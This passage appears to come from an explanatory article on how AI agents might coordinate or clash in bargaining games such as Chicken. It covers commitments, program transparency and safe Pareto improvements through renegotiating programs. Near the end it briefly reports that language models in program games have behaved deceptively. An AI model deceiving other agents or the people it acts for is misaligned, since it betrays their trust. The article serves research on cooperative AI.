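Soto asks why Alice's insistence on her standard should persuade Bob to adopt it. Bob could even punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his. An agreement of this kind also requires each agent to think about what the other will do, and an agent may commit early to avoid thinking about that. Soto still considers these agreements one of the more likely ways for superintelligences to coordinate.

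The programs also have to be able to read each other. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in practice an AI system may be able to question another system but not see how it works. It may know little more than which company or model family the other comes from. Alice may then be unable to detect Bob's commitment, and Bob may not know about the penalty that should have deterred him. The experiments by Duclaux and colleagues link transparency to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no conflict over who should yield, so the result may not carry over to Chicken.

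### Renegotiating before the crash

Players who can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their conflicts less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to the players' programs that leave every player at least as well off, whatever the original programs were. The players in their model may be wrong about each other, and each submits the program it believes is best.

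Such players can clash even if their programs can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. Each owner's payoff is 3 if they meet in her favourite time slot, 1 if they meet in the other owner's favourite, and 0 if they don't meet. Each player expects the other to submit a program that demands its favourite slot but gives way to programs that never yield. So both submit programs that never yield, and the meeting doesn't take place.

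A renegotiating program starts with a default, such as "always go straight". If it meets another renegotiating program and their defaults would clash, each proposes an outcome that is better for both players. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by making their programs renegotiate, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. Renegotiation changes the result only if the proposals match, and then nobody is worse off.

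The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's code. A fixed rule then picks an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under a stronger assumption about punishment, each player can include enough outcomes to guarantee itself a floor without expecting to lose by doing so. The floor is the lowest payoff the player gets in any efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

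In the Chicken game above, the floor is 1 for each driver, because a driver who swerves for a committed opponent gets 1. Two committed drivers would therefore get at least 1 each instead of 0. Their programs must be able to read each other and detect that both renegotiate, but the drivers don't need a shared idea of fairness. The paper also shows that players can't always expect more than the floor, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

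These results compare each program with a renegotiating version of itself, so they don't show that players would keep choosing the same defaults. If two committed drivers get 1 each, committing in the population example yields 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, while responding still yields 3 − 2p. Committing is then better whenever p is below 1, so the population moves towards everyone committing and getting 1, which is half their average when a crash gave each driver 0.

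In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents may demand more because they expect renegotiation to soften any conflict. Other agents might then renegotiate only with those whose demands don't depend on the prospect of renegotiation. He has two candidate definitions of this condition, but doesn't yet know which one agents would insist on.

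Agents might also lose the chance to renegotiate. In one of the agenda's examples, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. If they left out a renegotiation clause, it may be too late to add one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study agents whose commitments others can verify only afterwards. They find efficient algorithms for deciding whether an SPI exists in some cases, and prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

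There is little experimental evidence on this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games where players submit programs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports that language models in such games have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) outlines a way to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out an SPI. In his group's informal experience, these models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with plenty of context.
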